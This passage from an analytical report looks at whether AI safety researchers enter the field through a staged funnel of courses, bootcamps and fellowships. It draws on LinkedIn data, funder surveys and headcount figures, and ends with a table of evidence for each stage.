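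The "after" column is also censored, because the dataset includes people who were still on their fellowship when Clay looked and had not yet had a chance to do another. If a third of the profiles belonged to current or very recent fellows, the 72 people who took a later programme would be about 17% of the rest.

Clay estimates that the profiles cover a third to a half of everyone who attended. A commenter compared the 218 MATS profiles with the 446 fellows MATS says it has trained, and suggested that the missing people had either left the field and dropped the MATS name because nobody outside it would recognise it, or become senior enough to remove it from their profiles. The commenter thought the first explanation more likely.

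This matters most for another of Clay's figures, that around 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. Clay produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to decide who counted, and describes it as a rough indication. If 80% is right for alumni with profiles, and those without one are half as likely to be in the field, the share for all alumni would be between 53% and 60%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published writing on hiring and training in the field, also treats the 80% cautiously. Its author doubts that the true figure is much higher and gives several reasons why it could be lower, especially for short or remote programmes. MATS's own figure of about 80% for its older alumni gives Clay's estimate some support, but MATS is unusually prestigious and may place its fellows better than most programmes do.

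Readers also disagreed about whether a second fellowship is a bad sign. Clay thought it inefficient that more than 10% of fellows did another one. One commenter had found that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had already done MATS, and compared this to undergraduates trying several internships before they graduate. Another wondered how many people take a second fellowship mainly for the money and would be better off with a grant. These explanations have different implications for funders, but LinkedIn profiles don't show which of them apply.

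### Whether earlier steps help applicants

Even if few people take the steps in order, programmes might prefer those who do. MATS tells people who want to strengthen their applications to join research programmes such as SPAR or PIBBSS and bootcamps such as ARENA or ML4Good. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* includes a grid that sorts fellowships by how ready an applicant should be. MATS is in the last stage, with the fellowships at Anthropic, OpenAI and CHAI. The grid's maker filled it in with Claude's help and calls the placements "somewhat vibes based".

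The selection data give little sign that mentors favour applicants who have done more kinds of AI safety activity. For its summer 2026 round, MATS asked applicants which kinds they had taken part in, such as a structured course or a research programme. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares those answers with which applicants the mentors ranked. In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one would have ticked more kinds of activity about 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Among the 791 people who reached mentors on the empirical track, the figure was 51.8%, which is compatible with no relationship.

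This measure is crude because three courses count the same as one. A fault in the application form also swapped two follow-up questions, so people who ticked "research program" saw questions about courses, and vice versa. The answers about specific programmes are therefore reliable only for people who ticked both options. The analysis left those answers out, so it doesn't show whether ARENA graduates did better than other applicants. People with weaker backgrounds may also take more courses to make up for it, which would hide a real benefit.

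Another question on the form better predicted which applicants mentors would rank. MATS asked applicants to rank risks from AI and scored how closely their order matched one it had prepared. Of the applicants who scored in the top fifth, mentors ranked 15.1%, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. An introductory course might well teach people the expected answer, so it could help an applicant even though the number of activities hardly matters. But a person could also learn this from a few weeks of reading. Most of the high scorers' advantage came from the early screening, before mentors saw the applications.

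People can skip the middle of the funnel altogether. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* was written by someone MATS accepted for autumn 2026 to work with mentors from OpenAI's safety team. When they applied, their résumé listed no machine-learning or AI safety experience. Anthropic, whose fellowship is also in the grid's last stage, tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, published papers or previous machine-learning experience, and that successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Programmes that admit such people are judging what they can do, and the earlier steps are one of several ways to learn those skills.

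### What people say influenced them

The most often quoted evidence for the claim about cause comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In 2023 its capacity-building team, which funds training and outreach, asked several hundred people what had shaped their careers. One question asked for their four most important influences without offering a list, so people could give answers such as "my partner" as well as the names of programmes. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

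| Influence | Respondents who named it (of 329) |
|---|---|
| University groups | 82 (25%) |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 (20%) |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 (12%) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 (11%) |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps, MLAB and REMIX | 7 (2%) |
| MATS | 6 (2%) |
| AGISF online, the main introductory course | 5 (2%) |

The influences at the top of this table are mostly ways of hearing about the problem and meeting people who take it seriously, while courses and fellowships are at the bottom. On a quick reading, this suggests that the start of the funnel matters a great deal and the later stages hardly matter.

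The survey is weak evidence that the later steps had little influence. Only six of the 329 respondents (2%) named MATS, but few people other than its fellows are likely to name it, whereas anyone can read the 80,000 Hours website. The survey also mainly covered influences from 2020 to 2022, and MATS ran its first cohort in the winter of 2021–22. If 15 respondents had been fellows, six would be 40% of them, a very good result. The write-up doesn't report how many respondents had attended each programme, so the 2% could mean that MATS had little effect on its fellows, but more likely the sample included hardly any of them.

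The same goes for the introductory course, though here there is a hint that taking a course differs from being influenced by it. BlueDot, which grew out of that course, now counts nearly 1,000 former participants in full-time safety roles. Many people evidently take an introductory course before entering the field, and many of them may have decided to work on AI safety before they enrolled. They would appear in a record of the steps people took, but would have no reason to name the course as one of their four main influences. The opposite is true of Yudkowsky's writing, which 37 people named as an influence but which appears in no programme's records.

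The results also depend on who answered. To learn how well its grants had worked, the team invited employees of AI companies, staff at technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers, some of whom were only fairly likely to end up working on large-scale risks. It found them ad hoc, partly through organisations that recruit and train people. Someone who runs university groups for a living, for example, probably came through one. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have brought the team's own grantees to mind. The write-up acknowledges both problems and says the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but the published table is uncorrected.

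I would therefore not use the 60% as an estimate of how many people in AI safety owe their careers to funded programmes. A person might accurately name the main influences on their career and still have entered the field without them. In a comment quoted in the same article, Julian Hazell, who worked on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, says that a career grant and the GovAI fellowship were very important to his path. But he thinks he would probably have found his way into the work anyway, and that the programmes got him there much faster. He would count towards the 60%, but his case suggests only that programmes bring people in sooner.

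The funder had run a similar survey in autumn 2020, before most of today's AI safety programmes existed. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, reports that the 217 respondents worked, or planned to work, on a wide range of causes connected with the long-term future, including AI, general policy and building the effective altruism community, though a large group had not settled on anything. About 39% had a doctorate or were studying for one, and 61% had studied at one of fifteen leading universities. The respondents were not a sample of AI safety researchers, so the 39% is not an estimate of how many of those researchers had or were studying for a doctorate.

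The earlier survey is still useful because it asked about individual people as well as programmes. One breakdown in Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* gives organisations roughly 40% of the credit for increasing the good that respondents expected to do. It gives roughly 30% to conversations and other direct contact with particular people, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to groups and discussion forums. This measure is broader than entry into a field, but a funnel made up only of programmes would still leave out the share credited to personal contact, except where that contact happened at the programmes, as much of it may have.

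Respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20 on average. The student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40% and 55% of the credit given to all student groups. These four groups may have been exceptionally good, or the result may reflect whom the funder knew, since it sent most of the invitations to people its staff or advisers already considered promising. Rose also warns that the survey mainly records success stories. It contains very little about people who met the same groups and went elsewhere.

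Neither survey shows how people first encounter AI safety in 2026. According to the write-up of the 2023 results, many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, but by the time it was written, newcomers more often encountered AI safety directly. The university groups that 82 people named included both effective altruism groups and AI safety groups, and the mix has changed since.

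### The case for the funnel in 2026

Most of the evidence against the staged picture is older than the programmes. Anthropic's fellowship began in early 2025, and OpenAI's first round started on 14 September 2026, according to OpenAI. MATS moved to three rounds a year in 2026, when it added its first autumn cohort. Alex Turner and John Wentworth could not have followed the staged path because it did not exist when they entered the field, in 2018 and 2019 respectively.

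*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that fellowships now seem to be the default way into the field for researchers. It estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026, and reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Its author had been involved in AI safety for only four months, relied heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient Giving, and took the acceptance rates from research that was then unpublished. I still think the conclusion is right, because it fits with employers saying they want to have seen somebody work.

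Anthropic's programme is the clearest example of the last step in the staged picture, from a fellowship to a job. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full time on AI safety at the company. That is probably 50 to 70 people, depending on how many of the 200 are still on the fellowship. For comparison, McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff in total in September 2025. The company might have hired some of the fellows anyway, but this is still better evidence for the last step than anything in the older biographies.

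Those biographies also partly fit the funnel. Of the eleven people interviewed in 2022, five had begun their funded safety work with an internship or fellowship at an organisation such as CHAI or the Future of Humanity Institute. Supervised work before a permanent post was already common, and it has since been organised into named programmes with application rounds and stipends.

The claim is only about researchers. The same review reports that people in operations, communications and similar work have few programmes of their own, that fellowships mostly select for research skills, and that personal connections are the most promising way to a job. In governance it found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships, which by its guess produce several hundred people a year. But a fellowship is not enough for some government posts, which also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

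The number of graduates is also hard to reconcile with the size of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. At that growth rate, about 40% a year, the field would add about 440 people over the following year. If a fifth of the existing staff also left and were replaced, there would be room for about 660 newcomers. But if 80% of the 2026 fellows stayed in the field, as Clay's estimate suggests, between 1,600 and 2,000 people would need positions.

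At least one of these numbers must be wrong or out of date:

- The headcount is probably too low, as a reader of McAleese's analysis argued, naming organisations it had missed. But even a field twice the size, growing and losing people at the same rates, would have room for only about 1,320.
- The 80% is probably too high for the fellowships of 2026. It describes people from earlier and smaller cohorts who chose to put a fellowship on LinkedIn.
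- Some graduates are the same people. If one in eight had already completed another fellowship that year, 2,000 completions would represent about 1,750 people, so this explains only a little of the gap.
- The field may have grown much faster in 2026 than before, and nobody has published a headcount that would show it.

I suspect the first two account for most of the difference. Either way, the fellowships can now fill every junior research post several times over, and the hard step is getting a job afterwards. That agrees with MATS's interviews with employers, who had too few senior researchers to supervise the newcomers already available. With 2,000 people leaving the last stage of training, adding places at earlier stages would do little about the shortage of jobs.

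The answer also depends partly on how entry is defined. This report counts a full-time fellowship with a stipend as entry, even for people who never get a research job. With so many fellows and so few job openings, this definition almost guarantees that most people who entered research in 2026 will have done so through a fellowship. Counting from the first job instead would exclude fellows who never get one and give more weight to the professors and engineers who move straight into a lab. The claim that "most researchers now enter through fellowships" can therefore be true under this report's definition but uncertain if entry means a first job.

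### Stage by stage

There is a good deal of evidence on fellowships, some on bootcamps, and hardly any that follows the same people from an introductory course onwards. The last column includes people who took a step out of order, because several records don't show whether someone did that or repeated the step.

| Stage | Evidence that people pass through it | Evidence that people skip it | Evidence that people repeat it or take it out of order |
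|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Everyone does, by definition; 82 of 329 people named a university group as a main influence | None possible | Ryan Kidd read about the subject at school and came back to it around 2020 |
| Introductory course | BlueDot reports nearly 1,000 former participants in safety roles | Turner applied to CHAI in 2018 having read no results in the field | A grantmaker applied for a job first and took the course after being rejected |
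| Skills training | ARENA taught 143 people in five cohorts; Clay found seven direct links between it and MATS | MATS accepted someone for autumn 2026 with no machine-learning experience on their résumé | 16 of 54 people in two ARENA cohorts already came from safety work or fellowships |
| Part-time programme | Clay found 13 links between MATS and SPAR, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp | 173 of 218 MATS profiles list no other programme, though many are probably incomplete | No figures |
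| Full-time fellowship | Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows joined the company's safety work | Alex Irpan moved from robotics to safety within Google DeepMind | At least 43 direct moves between two late-stage fellowships; about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before |
| Job | About 80% of fellows with profiles, by Clay's rough estimate, work in the field | 21 of 72 MATS alumni surveyed in 2024 were researching independently | Many later moves, such as Jan Leike's from OpenAI to Anthropic |
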